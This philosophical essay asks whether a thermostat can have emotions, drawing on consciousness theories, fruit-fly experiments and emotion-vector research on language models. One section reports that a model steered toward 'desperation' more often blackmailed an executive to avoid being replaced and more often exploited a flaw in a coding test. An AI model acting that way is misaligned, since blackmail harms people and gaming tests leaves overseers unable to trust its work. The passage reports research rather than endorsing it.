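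According to integrated information theory, a thermostat's consciousness would depend on its wiring, so two thermostats could switch the heat at exactly the same temperatures although only one was conscious. When systems overlap, the theory counts only the one with the highest Φ. This gives it a way to decide whether the strip, the contacts and the boiler would be part of the conscious system, which Chalmers doesn't have.

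In 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that Φ can be very high in systems that do nothing intelligent. A large enough grid of simple logic gates, each connected to its neighbours, would have a higher Φ than a human brain. Aaronson thought this refuted the theory, but Tononi accepted that the grid would be conscious.

A grid with more experience than a person is harder to accept than a conscious thermostat. We can defend a theory that gives a thermostat a tiny amount of experience by saying that our intuitions about such small amounts are unreliable, but we can't defend the grid that way. Even if Tononi is right, we can't tell from a high Φ whether any of the grid's experience is unpleasant.

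### From telling hot from cold to minding

Even if there is something it is like for a thermostat when the room is cold, an emotion would also need valence. Chalmers's theory was not meant to explain valence. It deals mainly with simple perceptual experiences such as colour, and he lists complex emotional experiences among those he doesn't know how to include.

*Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* makes one suggestion about emotions, that a more intense emotion has a greater effect on later processing. A proportional controller's states differ in this way, though a standard thermostat's don't. But sounds and lights also vary in intensity, and a brighter light needn't be better or worse than a dim one.

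Someone can tell which of two bowls of water is warmer without preferring one of them, so distinguishing hot from cold isn't the same as minding whether something is hot or cold. Chalmers compares the thermostat's experiences to those of black, white and grey, which can be entirely neutral.

We couldn't use the double-aspect principle to work out which of the thermostat's experiences was the bad one. The thermostat's contact is either open or closed. Considered purely as information, these two states are just different from each other, and swapping them would leave the structure the same. Chalmers accepts that structure doesn't fix everything about an experience, because we can imagine someone who sees red where others see green even though all the relations between colours are the same. By the same reasoning, we can imagine that a thermostat enjoys the cold, or that it has two experiences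 and is indifferent to both.

The obvious reply is that the two states have different effects, since only a closed contact turns on the heat. Perhaps a state is bad for a system if the system is set to get out of it. Fever offers some support for this. An infection raises the body's target temperature, much as someone might turn up a thermostat's dial, and a person can then shiver and feel unpleasantly cold even though the room is as warm as before.

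One could go further and say that a thermostat is a better candidate for displeasure than for sensation. The temperature at which its contact closes depends on the dial, so a closed contact indicates only that the room is too cold for the setting, not how warm the room is. If any experience accompanies the closed contact, it might be more like bare dissatisfaction than like feeling cold.

But people constantly correct things without minding them. Our pupils narrow in bright light, and our kidneys correct the amount of water in our blood, usually without our feeling anything. A driver on a straight road may be content while making small steering corrections. So being set to correct a state isn't enough to make it unpleasant, even in someone who can have unpleasant experiences. The thermostat's closed contact could equally go with a bare urge to heat the room, or with a signal as neutral as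 a green light.

For the person shivering with a fever, the cold is worse than other states she could be in, and this comparison affects more than one of her responses. She will put up with some cold to fetch a blanket, but not to fetch a newspaper. The cold distracts her from her book, and she may learn to keep a blanket nearby. Most importantly, the unpleasantness is part of how the cold feels to her. A thermostat would need at least some of these features before we had much reason to attribute valence to it, and it would need the last one to feel that valence.

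An engineer could add most of them. A controller could weigh the cold against the cost of fuel, interrupt its other tasks and learn which rooms to heat first. In his further reply to Searle, Chalmers points out that many mental words have a strong sense that requires consciousness and a weak sense that depends only on how a state functions. Subliminal perception, for example, is perception only in the weak sense. He might likewise say that this controller feels displeasure in a weak sense.

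Even if the controller also had experiences, it might still lack displeasure in the strong sense, which requires the displeasure itself to be felt. The controller might experience only something like a change from grey to white, while its evaluation of the cold remained unfelt.

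## What it would mean for emotion to come in degrees

The claim that a thermostat has "a little emotion" can mean at least five different things, most of which don't apply to a thermostat. It may seem like a safe compromise to someone reluctant to say either that a thermostat has an emotion or that it has none.

### Five meanings of "a little emotion"

When we say that someone feels a little emotion, we usually mean that the emotion is weak. Mild annoyance at a dripping tap is just as much an emotion as rage is. A thermostat could have a little emotion in this sense only if it had an emotion to begin with. A proportional controller with a gain of 500 watts per degree supplies 50 watts when the room is a tenth of a degree too cold. This small response is a weak emotion only if the controller's response to a freezing room is a strong emotion.

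We might instead mean that a state only partly counts as an emotion. "Bald" is vague, so a man with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. "Emotion" is vague too, and many people would hesitate to call startle or boredom an emotion. A thermostat's state might be another unclear case, but vague words also have clear negative cases. A man with a full head of hair isn't even slightly bald, and a thermostat might be as far from having an emotion as he is from being bald.

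Something can also have some components of an emotion and lack others. Someone who has just run upstairs has a racing heart, as a frightened person does, without being afraid. If Sloman is right that "emotion" refers to a loose cluster of abilities, there may be no set of components that every emotion must have. A thermostat clearly has at least one component, a state that makes it turn on the heating when the room is cold. It is less clear that this amounts to a small degree of emotion, since a wheel is a component of a car but isn't a car to a small degree.

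A creature could also have few kinds of emotion. A baby can't feel nostalgia, but it can be thoroughly miserable. A thermostat with only two states would have about the smallest possible range, though again only if at least one of those states were an emotion.

Sometimes "a little" describes how confident we are that a thermostat has an emotion, rather than how much emotion it has. A person who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the thermostat minds the cold doesn't think that it minds by 1 per cent. Such low confidence can be reasonable, but it reflects our evidence rather than a property of the device.

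People who say that a thermostat has a minimal emotion usually need to claim that its state partly counts as an emotion. The main argument for this is that no sharp boundary separates simple controllers from animals.

### The gradualist argument

The argument has three premises:

1. A long series of small changes connects simple controllers to animals.
2. Some of those animals have emotions.
3. No small change creates emotion in something that had none.
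4. So the simplest controllers have at least a little emotion.

Michael Levin, a biologist who studies how groups of cells build bodies, has assembled much of the evidence for the first premise. His *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) is more about cognition and goals than emotion, but the same considerations apply. It is implausible that a parent with no true preferences ever had a child with them, or that an embryo acquires them at a single moment. Engineers could in principle fill the remaining gaps by building any mixture of human and machine, from a person with a brain implant, who is perhaps 95 per cent human and 5 per cent machine, to a robot with a few cultured human brain cells.

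A series of cases running from a thermostat to an animal has to pass through machines that someone could build, such as Dennett's enriched thermostat, because animals did not evolve from thermostats. Nothing seems to rule out such a series, and few people deny that some animals have emotions.

The third premise is the doubtful one. It seems plausible because any two neighbours in the series are almost identical, but that doesn't guarantee that the thermostat has any emotion. Suppose we could measure emotion from 0 to 1, and that a thousand steps lead from a thermostat to a person. The amount might stay at 0 for the first 400 steps and then rise by 1/600 at each step. Step 401 would create emotion where there was none, but only 1/600 of the scale, and the gradualist hasn't said why that is impossible.

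The third premise also supports the opposite conclusion. If a thermostat has no emotion and no small change creates any, then people have none either. Dennett discusses an argument of this form that he credits to the philosopher David Sanford. Every mammal has a mammal for a mother, but there have been only finitely many mammals, so there can't have been any. We avoid this absurd conclusion by accepting that mammals began gradually, with no identifiable first one, rather than by deciding that bacteria are very slightly mammals. Life probably began gradually too, and nobody infers from this that a water molecule is slightly alive.

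Levin's hybrids don't close the gap. We can mix wine and water in any proportion, but one of the proportions is no wine.

*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* also answers the objection that thermostats have no goals or preferences. It argues that true goals, whatever they are, must have evolved from minimal versions, and that a simple circuit that keeps something constant is an ideal candidate for the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity. This is a good argument about goals, because correcting deviations is part of how people pursue them. It is weaker for emotion, because a precursor of something needn't be a small amount of it. For example, some dinosaurs had feathers long before their descendants could fly, but having feathers was not a small degree of flight.

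Levin's later work allows for things with no intelligence at all. In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) attribute some degree of intelligence to a home thermostat because it has persistence and plasticity. It keeps working towards a goal despite difficulties and can reach it from different starting points. A lump of granite has neither property, so it has no intelligence. They also believe that subjective experience emerges at some point on the spectrum of intelligence, though they have no clear view of how. If experience can begin partway along that spectrum, emotion can too.

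A more recent defence, *Taming of the abrupt emergence*, reconstructs the argument from continuity in Dennett's and Levin's work and uses it to support gradualism about consciousness against the idea that consciousness began abruptly. Even if consciousness emerged gradually, it still had a beginning.

### Three ways to compare simple and complex systems

Writers who apply mental words to simple systems don't all use the same scale. Dennett, in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), recommends the word "sorta". A small child who says her daddy is a doctor sorta believes it, because she understands only part of what being a doctor involves. Dennett thinks we need the word to explain how clever things can consist of stupid parts. Each part sorta does a job, well enough for the next level up to rely on it.

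The "sorta" scale therefore measures competence. Before calling a thermostat sorta afraid of the cold, we would have to say which job it does poorly. That job can't be keeping the room warm, since the thermostat does that properly. If the job of fear is to direct attention to a danger and prepare several ways of escaping it, the thermostat doesn't do that job even poorly.

The philosopher Carrie Figdor wouldn't add "sorta". In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), she defends literalism about psychological predicates such as "decides" and "prefers". She argues that when biologists say a fruit fly decides, the word refers to the same property as it does for a person, not a thinner one, and the statement can be literally true. Dennett suggests planting apple varieties that are "cautious about concluding that it is spring" in places with late spring storms. A literalist would ask whether the trees have the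 same property that cautious people have.

Figdor's best evidence comes from mathematical models that fit very different creatures. One model of human choice assumes that people accumulate noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. It also fits fruit flies choosing between odours, where the flies take longer if the odours are more alike. On this view, the fly decides as fully as we do and differs from us in the model's quantities, such as how quickly the evidence builds up. A literalist about emotion would need a model of, say, human fear that also fitted a thermostat. A thermostat doesn't accumulate evidence, so the model of choice doesn't even show that it decides.

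Levin orders systems by how we can influence them, and calls the result the axis of persuadability. He gives four examples:

| System | How to change what it does |
|---|---|
| Mechanical clock | Rebuild its parts |
| Thermostat or similar circuit | Change its setting |
| Trainable animal | Reward or punish it |
| Person | Give a rational argument |

The further down the table a system is, the less we need to know about how it works. Someone who turns a thermostat's dial doesn't have to know how the boiler produces heat. A trainer can teach a pigeon to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts without knowing anything about its neurons, because the pigeon makes the necessary changes to itself.

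This scale places a system by which method gives the most prediction and control for the least knowledge and effort. Levin says we have to find a system's position by experiment, and that the result depends partly on the observer. He also rejects scare quotes, because he sees no absolute difference between a thing that knows and one that "knows". But he doesn't think every mental word is useful for everything on the scale. He warns that someone who attributes "hopes and dreams" to a thermostat has placed it too far towards the human end and gains no prediction or control.

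Levin's scale, even if it is a good one, doesn't measure emotion. *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings* (Adolphs and Andler, 2018) places emotions at a level of control between reflexes and deliberation. A person who calmly changes her mind after hearing a good argument is at the far end of Levin's scale, but she may be less emotional at that moment than a startled horse.

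### Flies and shadows

Biologists who study insects have a more direct way to compare emotions across species. In *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny*, Anderson and Adolphs (2014) look for emotion primitives, four properties that emotions in general seem to share, rather than asking whether a fly feels fear.

Scalability means the state can be stronger or weaker, and its strength affects behaviour. An octopus camouflages itself when a threat is distant, then squirts ink and flees as the threat gets closer. Valence means the state is positive or negative. Anderson and Adolphs suggest looking for pairs of opposite behaviours, the simplest being approach and withdrawal. Persistence means the state outlasts whatever caused it. Generalisation means a state caused by one thing affects responses to others. For example, after researchers shook honeybees vigorously, the bees responded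 more pessimistically to an ambiguous smell.

In their 2014 paper, Anderson and Adolphs asked whether an insect that flees from a shadow is showing a mere reflex or a lasting internal state. William Gibson, Anderson and colleagues tested this in fruit flies in *Behavioral Responses to a Repetitive Visual Threat Stimulus Express a Persistent State* (2015). They repeatedly passed a dark paddle over flies in a closed arena and tracked the flies' movements.

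The flies ran faster and hopped more as the number of shadows increased, and occasionally froze. Even starving flies left their food, Gibson told Vice. They took longer to return when there had been more shadows. According to Caltech's *Do Fruit Flies Have Emotions?*, the flies ran around the arena for several seconds until their arousal faded. Anderson said that this internal state could influence their behaviour for minutes after the threat had passed.

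Gibson and his colleagues could model these results with a leaky integrator, which is like a bucket with a hole in it. Each shadow adds to the level of arousal, which constantly drains away:

change in arousal per second = shadows per second − k × arousal

Here the constant k sets how fast the arousal drains. Suppose that each shadow adds 1 unit, that half the arousal drains away every 10 seconds, and that a fly returns to its food when the level falls to a quarter of a unit. After one shadow, the fly stays away for 20 seconds. After four shadows in quick succession, the level starts at about 4 and takes 40 seconds to fall to a quarter of a unit.

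A standard thermostat has no such integrator. If the room briefly drops below 19°C four times before it warms up, the contact is closed, just as it would be after one drop.

The experiment is good evidence that something inside the fly outlasts the shadow and affects its later behaviour. The evidence for negative valence is less direct, since it depends mainly on the flies leaving food they wanted. *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila* adds support, reporting that longer periods of isolation, sexual deprivation or mechanical shock produced larger changes in how flies behaved in an open arena. It also cites a study in which repeatedly winning or losing fights affected how flies explored objects and crossed gaps. *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates* describes flies that became less interested in courtship and sweet food after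 prolonged vibration, although they still responded normally to light. Antidepressants reversed the accompanying brain changes.

None of this requires much machinery, however. An engineer could make a leaky integrator from a capacitor and a resistor and connect it to a heater, so that each cold draught added charge and the heat stayed on until the charge leaked away. Anderson and Adolphs consider the objection that insects may just be complicated little robots. They answer that robots without central emotion states have no emotions by definition, and that insects with such states are not "robots". But they also think it may one day be possible to approximate these states in a computer. Their answer therefore doesn't rule out emotion in the heater, and only a fuller account of what makes a state emotional could do so.

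### Four systems compared

The table below compares the standard thermostat, Braitenberg's fearful vehicle, a fly and a person on the four properties. A score of 0 means that the property is absent, 1 that it is present in a very simple form, 2 that it is richer, and 3 that it is as rich as in people. The scores are rough judgments.

| | Thermostat | Fearful vehicle | Fly | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
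| Scalability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Valence | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Persistence | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Generalisation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The thermostat scores 0 for scalability because its heat is either on or off, whereas the vehicle moves faster in brighter light. Each gets 1 for valence on a generous reading, since the thermostat works against the cold and the vehicle usually turns away from the lamp. The thermostat gets 1 for persistence because once the room has been below 19°C, the heat stays on at 20°C. The vehicle gets 0 because it stops fleeing when someone turns off the lamp. Neither generalises, since each has only one kind of input affecting one kind of output.

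The person scores higher than the fly on every property, and the fly scores higher than both machines, so they rank in that order however we weight the properties. But the order of the two machines depends on the weights, because the thermostat has persistence without scalability and the vehicle has the reverse. If we weight the properties equally, each machine has a total of 2. Counting persistence twice puts the thermostat ahead by 3 to 2, and counting scalability twice puts the vehicle ahead by the same margin.

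Researchers disagree about which property matters most. *State-dependent judgement bias in Drosophila* calls valence "arguably the key defining characteristic of emotion". *Animal emotion*, a review of definitions, says that Anderson and Adolphs use scalability and generalisation to distinguish emotions from reflexes. Anderson and Adolphs themselves say that persistence also distinguishes the two.

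The properties may not be independent. In the fly model, one leaky integrator produces both the stronger response to more shadows and the longer delay before the fly returns to food. If we add the scores for scalability and persistence, we may be counting the same mechanism twice.

Even a single property can be hard to measure on one scale. If persistence meant how long a state lasts, the thermostat could score higher than the fly, because its contact could stay closed for days in a room that remains at exactly 20°C. We gave the fly a higher score because its arousal fades with time and grows with repeated threats, but this is a judgment about what kind of persistence matters.

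Whether the thermostat has any emotion at all depends on a less obvious choice, whether to add the scores or multiply them. Adding assumes that each property contributes something by itself. But perhaps a state is emotional only to the extent that it has all four together, in which case we should multiply. The thermostat's score then falls from 2 out of 12 to 0 out of 81. The vehicle also scores 0, and the fly scores 16. We could know everything about the four systems and still not know whether to add or multiply.

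Emotion could come in degrees without having a unit of measurement, just as one city can be more cosmopolitan than another without there being a unit of cosmopolitanism. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* makes a similar point about cognition, whose degree is "not a single parameter" but a shorthand for a range of capacities. But "the thermostat has a little emotion" may have no definite meaning until we say which properties we are counting and how we combine them.

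### Does consciousness have degrees?

These scores don't measure feeling. Gibson told Caltech that his group's work "cannot get at the question of whether or not flies have feelings". Adolphs and Andler set feelings aside, betting that this will produce a useful theory of emotion sooner. But if an emotion has to be felt, whether a thermostat could have a slight emotion depends on whether it could be slightly conscious.

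Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness comes in degrees. The question is partly whether some conscious things are more conscious than others, and partly whether there are borderline cases, in which it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that something is conscious at all. The answers can differ. For example, some objects have more mass than others, but nothing is on the borderline between having mass and having none.

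Andrew Lee's *Degrees of Consciousness* (2023) defends the idea that one creature can be more conscious than another against the charge that the idea is confused. Lee argues that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory of consciousness is true, but that most theories imply it does.

Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argue in *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016) that sedation, sleep and the states that follow a coma differ along several dimensions, including what a person can experience and what they can do with that experience. They reject the single scale that doctors often imply when they speak of these states as higher or lower levels of consciousness. A dreamer may have vivid experiences but be unable to respond to a question, while a drowsy patient may answer but notice very little. As with the thermostat and the vehicle, there may be no fact about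 which is higher overall.

Eric Schwitzgebel's *Borderline Consciousness* (2023) argues that consciousness has borderline cases. Otherwise, he says, we would have to accept that almost everything is conscious, that hardly anything except people is, or that consciousness appears suddenly somewhere in between. He finds all three less plausible than borderline cases. The usual objection is that we can't imagine being in such a case, since any experience we imagine is definitely an experience. Schwitzgebel thinks this test is unfair. If imagining anything from the inside requires imagining a definite experience, we should expect to fail to imagine an indefinite one even if borderline cases exist.

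If Schwitzgebel is wrong and there are no borderline cases, the third premise of the gradualist argument becomes much harder to defend for felt emotion. Either some small change creates feeling where there was none, or everything in the series has feelings, including the thermostat. The first felt emotion might be faint and might be the only one its owner could have, but it would be fully a feeling. "The thermostat has a little emotion" could still mean that its feeling is weak, that it has few kinds of feeling, or that we have a little confidence that it feels anything, but not that its state is partly a feeling. The functional properties in the table would still come in degrees, but a low score on them wouldn't be a small amount of feeling.

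Even if Schwitzgebel is right, his view gives gradualists only limited support. The unclear region might include worms or jellyfish but fall far short of thermostats. If a thermostat were a borderline case, it would be indeterminate whether it felt anything, so it would not be definitely true that it felt a little.

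## Whether the word still explains anything

Even if a thermostat's state counts as an emotion to some small degree, saying so may tell us nothing about the thermostat. In 2004, Sloman described how a broad definition can make trivial the common claim that intelligence requires emotion. If "emotion" covers every goal and preference, the claim means only that nothing would act without a motive or choose without a preference, which Hume had already noted and which needs no experiment to confirm. If "emotion" means one part of a system disrupting the normal work of another, the claim is false, because such disruptions often interfere with sensible decisions.

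Whether a thermostat has an emotion depends on how broadly we use the word. In the broad sense it does, but this means only that the thermostat has something like a goal, which we already knew. In the narrow sense it doesn't, because a thermostat has only one process, so an emotion would have nothing to disrupt. Biologists who study emotion in flies use a sense somewhere in between, but anyone who applies such a sense to a thermostat still has to show what the word adds to a plain description of the device.

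### What "fear" should predict

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained that AI researchers used "wishful mnemonics", naming parts of their programs after abilities they hoped the programs had. Calling a procedure "learn" doesn't show that the program learns, and Sloman makes the same criticism of programs with variables called "angry" or "frightened". Sloman himself wrote a program like this, with simulated robots that can be glum, surprised, neutral or happy, but he describes it as only an elementary teaching tool.

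McDermott's complaint suggests testing a name by replacing it with an arbitrary one. If we call the thermostat's closed contact "S7" instead of "fear of the cold", we can still predict everything the thermostat does, because S7 begins when the room falls below 19°C and ends when it rises above 21°C. If we renamed a person's fear in the same way, we would be less able to predict what the person does.

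Suppose a driver skids on ice and drifts a metre out of her lane. If we know only the size of this error, we can predict that she will steer back. If we also know that she is frightened, we can predict that her hands will still shake once the car is back in its lane, and that she will lose track of what her passenger is saying. Later she may brake at wet leaves as well as at ice, and decide that she doesn't mind arriving late. So calling a state fear should lead us to expect four things that we couldn't predict from the size of an error alone: the state should persist after its cause has gone, interfere with other tasks, transfer to new situations, and change priorities.

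Persistence and transfer are also on Anderson and Adolphs's list of emotion primitives, but the purpose of this test is to decide whether the word "emotion" is worth using, much as McCarthy asked whether an ascription was useful as well as legitimate. So a state could fail the test and still be an emotion.

Any one of the four features shows little by itself, because some of them are easy to build. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) describes a language-model agent that carries a numerical "affect" from one turn of a conversation to the next. One simple updating rule was enough to make this affect last and recover after hostile inputs. A version that recalculated its affect at every turn showed neither recovery nor hysteresis.

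Emotion words can explain more about a very simple animal than about a thermostat. *Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response* reports that roundworms, which have only about 300 nerve cells, flee from an electric shock, keep fleeing after it stops, and ignore food, although food is normally one of the strongest influences on their behaviour. The worms also speed up when there is a lot of oxygen, but then they still recognise a patch of food and stay at its edge. "The worm is moving fast" describes both cases, but only a description closer to "fear" would lead us to expect the shocked worm to ignore the food.

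The standard thermostat does much worse:

| If it were afraid of the cold | What the thermostat does |
|---|---|
| The fear would outlast its cause | Keeps heating between 19°C and 21°C, as its switching rule already says |
| Its other tasks would suffer | Has no other tasks |
| It would respond differently to other things | Responds only to the temperature and the dial |
| Its priorities would change | Has one priority, the setting, which the cold doesn't affect |

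We would also expect a frightened system to respond more strongly to a room at 5°C than to one at 18°C, but the thermostat responds to both in the same way. It is just a switch that controls the heating, and its position shows which of two temperatures the room crossed last. We can call that an emotion, but doing so won't help us predict anything more about the thermostat.

### The comparison with mass

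Someone who thinks the thermostat has an emotion could accept all of this. A word can be true of something without telling us much about it. A grain of dust has mass in exactly the same sense as a planet, though few people would be interested to hear that the grain has mass.

This is a fair reply to anyone who infers that the thermostat has no emotion from the fact that the word is uninformative. But mass tells us more about the grain than emotion tells us about the thermostat. The acceleration of an object is the force on it divided by its mass:

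acceleration = force / mass

A force of a billionth of a newton accelerates a grain with a mass of a billionth of a kilogram at one metre per second squared. A grain with twice the mass would accelerate half as fast. Even for a mass this small, we can use the word to make a prediction we couldn't have made without it. Sloman uses mass as an example of a concept that gets its meaning from its place in a theory, through its relations with concepts such as force and energy. No comparable theory connects a thermostat's emotion with anything else about it.

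Mass also has an agreed unit, which emotion lacks, but I don't want to rest much on that.

Mass is a single quantity because different ways of comparing it agree. If a balance shows that one stone has twice the mass of another, the same push will accelerate it half as much. This agreement doesn't depend on having a unit, and people could compare stones on a balance before anyone had defined the kilogram. We have no such agreement for emotion. For example, whether the thermostat or Braitenberg's fearful vehicle ranks higher depends on whether persistence or scalability counts for more. The comparison with mass therefore fails, and defining a unit of emotion would not fix it.

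As *Do bots feel bad?* explains, Ren and colleagues tried to construct a scale for language models. They had 56 models compare pairs of experiences, mostly conversations, and say which had made them "more happy / less sad". The answers were consistent enough for the researchers to give each experience a number, and they also located a zero point between good and bad. But when they asked models to rate their happiness directly from 1 to 7, the ratings had an average correlation of only 0.47 with the first scale, though the two agreed better in more capable models. Each model's numbers also come from its own choices, so we can't tell from them whether a 2 for one model is as much as a 2 for another, and a thermostat can't make such choices at all.

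Another reason to use the same word for simple and complex systems is that it can reveal continuities between them. *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* treats valence, scalability, persistence and similar features as the dimensions of a single space, in which we can compare any emotion with any other. Researchers who avoid the plain word need substitutes. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* lists several, including "fear-like", capitalised names such as RAGE, and Joseph LeDoux's "survival circuits".

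But the features make these comparisons possible, whatever we call them. We can say that a fly's arousal fades over several seconds and that a thermostat has hysteresis without calling either an emotion. Engineers and biologists already share the words "feedback" and "set point", which describe a real similarity between a thermostat and an animal that regulates its temperature. Sloman allows that one notion of fear may apply to any architecture. Under this notion, a system is afraid when some part of it registers that it must avoid or stop a possible harm. He thinks the notion would mislead us if it suggested that insects, rabbits and people share a mechanism of fear in the way that all oxides contain oxygen.

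### Emotion vectors in a language model

Language models are a useful contrast, because researchers have found states inside them that help predict what they do. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write short stories about characters who felt that emotion, without using the word for it. They averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This gave them an "emotion vector" for each emotion, a direction in the model's internal activity.

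The vectors responded to the meaning of a text, not just its wording. When a user reported feeling great after taking the painkiller Tylenol, the "terrified" vector was more active if the dose was 8,000 milligrams than if it was 1,000.

The researchers also steered the model, meaning they altered its activity along these vectors. In one test, the model played an assistant that learns from company emails that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, it had to write a program to pass a speed test that was too strict to pass without exploiting a pattern in the test data. The table shows how often the model used blackmail in the first test and exploited the pattern in the second.

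| | Unaltered | More "desperate" | Less "calm" | Less "desperate" or more "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 22% | 72% | 66% | 0% |
| Trick on the speed test | 30% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The researchers ran the blackmail test on an earlier version of the model because the final version too often recognised that it was being tested. In the speed test, the model's writing showed no clear sign of desperation when it was steered towards "desperate".

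Similar methods work on other models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed behaviour even in a model with 124 million parameters. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found that emotional directions were consistent across several languages.

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model represents emotion concepts and that these representations influence its behaviour. They say their results don't show that it feels anything, but they still find it useful to say it has "functional emotions". *Do bots feel bad?* quotes bolder remarks by one of them, Chris Olah. He said that Anthropic finds internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", then added that he didn't know what that meant.

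### Whether the vectors pass the test

The vectors do best on transfer, since researchers extracted them from stories about people and then used them to change how the model wrote code. *Do bots feel bad?* also assesses a similar finding by Han and colleagues, who trained a small model to reach rewarded squares in a maze and avoid penalised ones. They extracted a direction associated with the penalised squares. Steering along it made the model interrupt and restart its reasoning about maths problems, lose confidence in its answers and refuse more requests. Steering had the same effects on models that had never seen the maze, so the direction must have existed before the training.

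There is also good evidence of changed priorities. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, then ranked the activities by Elo score, the rating system used in chess. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. These results show that an imposed state can change the model's choices, but not how much the state normally affects them. Gilg and colleagues found a direction that could make a model choose a task it would otherwise have avoided, yet removing that direction left the model's ordinary choices almost unchanged.

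The evidence on interference is more mixed. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* argues that each pass through the network has a fixed structure, so an emotion vector can't narrow attention or speed up a decision as fear does in people. This may be true of a single pass, but a model makes many passes while it works on a problem. The model that kept restarting its maths, for example, took longer to decide. In the blackmail test, strong anger also disrupted the model's plan. The model told the whole company about the affair and so gave up its leverage.

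Persistence is the hardest of the four to assess. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. They looked for a lasting emotional state belonging to a particular speaker but didn't find convincing evidence of one. Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, could still detect the emotional tone of an opening passage hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) later. But a language model can use the earlier text whenever it produces a new word, so the cause of the state never quite goes away during a conversation. To find out whether anything besides the text persists, researchers could steer a model briefly, replace whatever it wrote in the meantime with neutral text, and check whether its behaviour still differed.

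These states pass much of the test that the thermostat fails. Calling the model "desperate" is more informative than saying it is failing at its task, because it leads us to expect blackmail and cheating as well as further attempts. The predictions aren't perfect, since steering towards either happiness or sadness reduced blackmail, when we might have expected them to have opposite effects.

But we would expect much the same behaviour if the model were working out what a desperate character would do. The same vectors are active whether the emotion belongs to the user, the assistant or someone in a story. A novelist can use the concept of despair to decide what a character does next without being in despair. *Functional Emotion Without Character* therefore says that the strongest evidence concerns emotion concepts, "not complete artificial emotions".

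The test therefore shows only whether an emotion word helps to explain what a system does, not whether the system has an emotion. "Desperate" may explain a language model's behaviour even if the model isn't desperate. Conversely, the thermostat's state may count as an emotion on some definitions, although calling it one explains nothing.

Experiments on mood in animals suggest a way to distinguish having an emotion from portraying one. Researchers train an animal to approach one signal for a reward and stay away from another to avoid a punishment, then show it a signal in between. Animals in a bad state are often more likely to stay away. According to *Do bots feel bad?*, none of the three main studies it examines looked for such a bias in language models. If steering a model towards "afraid" made it treat an ambiguous signal as a warning, even in a task with no character to portray, the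 result would be harder to explain as a performance.

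## Whether small degrees of emotion carry moral weight

If a dog is frightened, we usually take that as reason enough to stop whatever is frightening it. This creates a dilemma for anyone who says that a thermostat has an emotion. If every emotion matters morally, then a thermostat in a cold room matters, and perhaps we should shut the window for its sake. If the thermostat's emotion doesn't matter, then we can't conclude that the dog matters just because it has an emotion.

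In *Complexity is a cop-out*, the blogger jackmastermind asks whether leaving the windows open in winter is wrong because it goes against the thermostat's preference. He or she argues that complexity can't be what matters, because then an absurdly elaborate machine for doing a simple job would matter more than a plain one. If the thermostat doesn't matter, it must be because it lacks some particular property, and we need a reason to care about that property. The post gives the example of a man who has only ever known people with blue eyes, and who ignores the welfare of the first brown-eyed person he meets. Everyone he already cared about has blue eyes, but that doesn't make blue eyes a reason for caring.

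People have tried to avoid the dilemma by giving very simple systems very little moral weight, by counting only felt emotions, or by making moral standing depend on our relationships with things.

### Very small weights

Brian Tomasik is willing to give even very simple systems some moral weight. His paper *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) is mainly about programs that learn from numerical rewards and punishments. He argues that sentience comes in degrees, and that these programs carry out simplified versions of operations that affect an animal's welfare. He concludes that they deserve a very small amount of moral consideration.

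Tomasik then asks whether learning is necessary. A program could learn to run the heating, and might then behave just like a thermostat that had followed fixed rules from the start. He also imagines an elderly woman who loses the ability to learn from rewards. She would still act on what she had learned and could tell us about her experiences, and we would still care about her. Her case is a good reason to think learning isn't necessary, but she has much else that a thermostat lacks. Tomasik is more confident about complex rule-following systems than about simple ones, whose moral weight he says can be "exceedingly minuscule".

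*A conversation with Brian Tomasik* (2016), the charitable funder Open Philanthropy's notes on his discussion with its researcher Luke Muehlhauser, gives Tomasik's reason for thinking the weight isn't zero. He thinks of a concept as having typical examples at its centre and everything else at some distance from them. Nothing is infinitely far away, so everything fits every concept a little. A turtle might fit "mammal" to 0.1 per cent, and an electron might fit "conscious" to 0.01 per cent.

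Muehlhauser replies that an electron isn't furniture even to a tiny degree, although "furniture" has no sharp boundary, and that someone who loves contemporary brutalist architecture in Ukraine shouldn't therefore feel a slight affection for sea slugs. Tomasik answers that such tiny degrees become important only when the numbers are enormous. He says an agent that wanted as many tables as possible would have to decide whether an electron counts as a table, because there are so many electrons. That is true, but the agent could decide that an electron doesn't count. Tomasik's way of measuring distance guarantees that nothing scores zero, but we don't have to use it.

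Using the degree of emotion to set its moral weight can also be circular. Tomasik (2014), in *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness*, proposes that we call a process conscious to whatever degree we feel moral concern about it. On this definition, we can't use a thermostat's degree of consciousness to work out how much concern it deserves, because we would have to settle the concern first. Someone who feels no concern for thermostats could rate their consciousness at zero without making a mistake.

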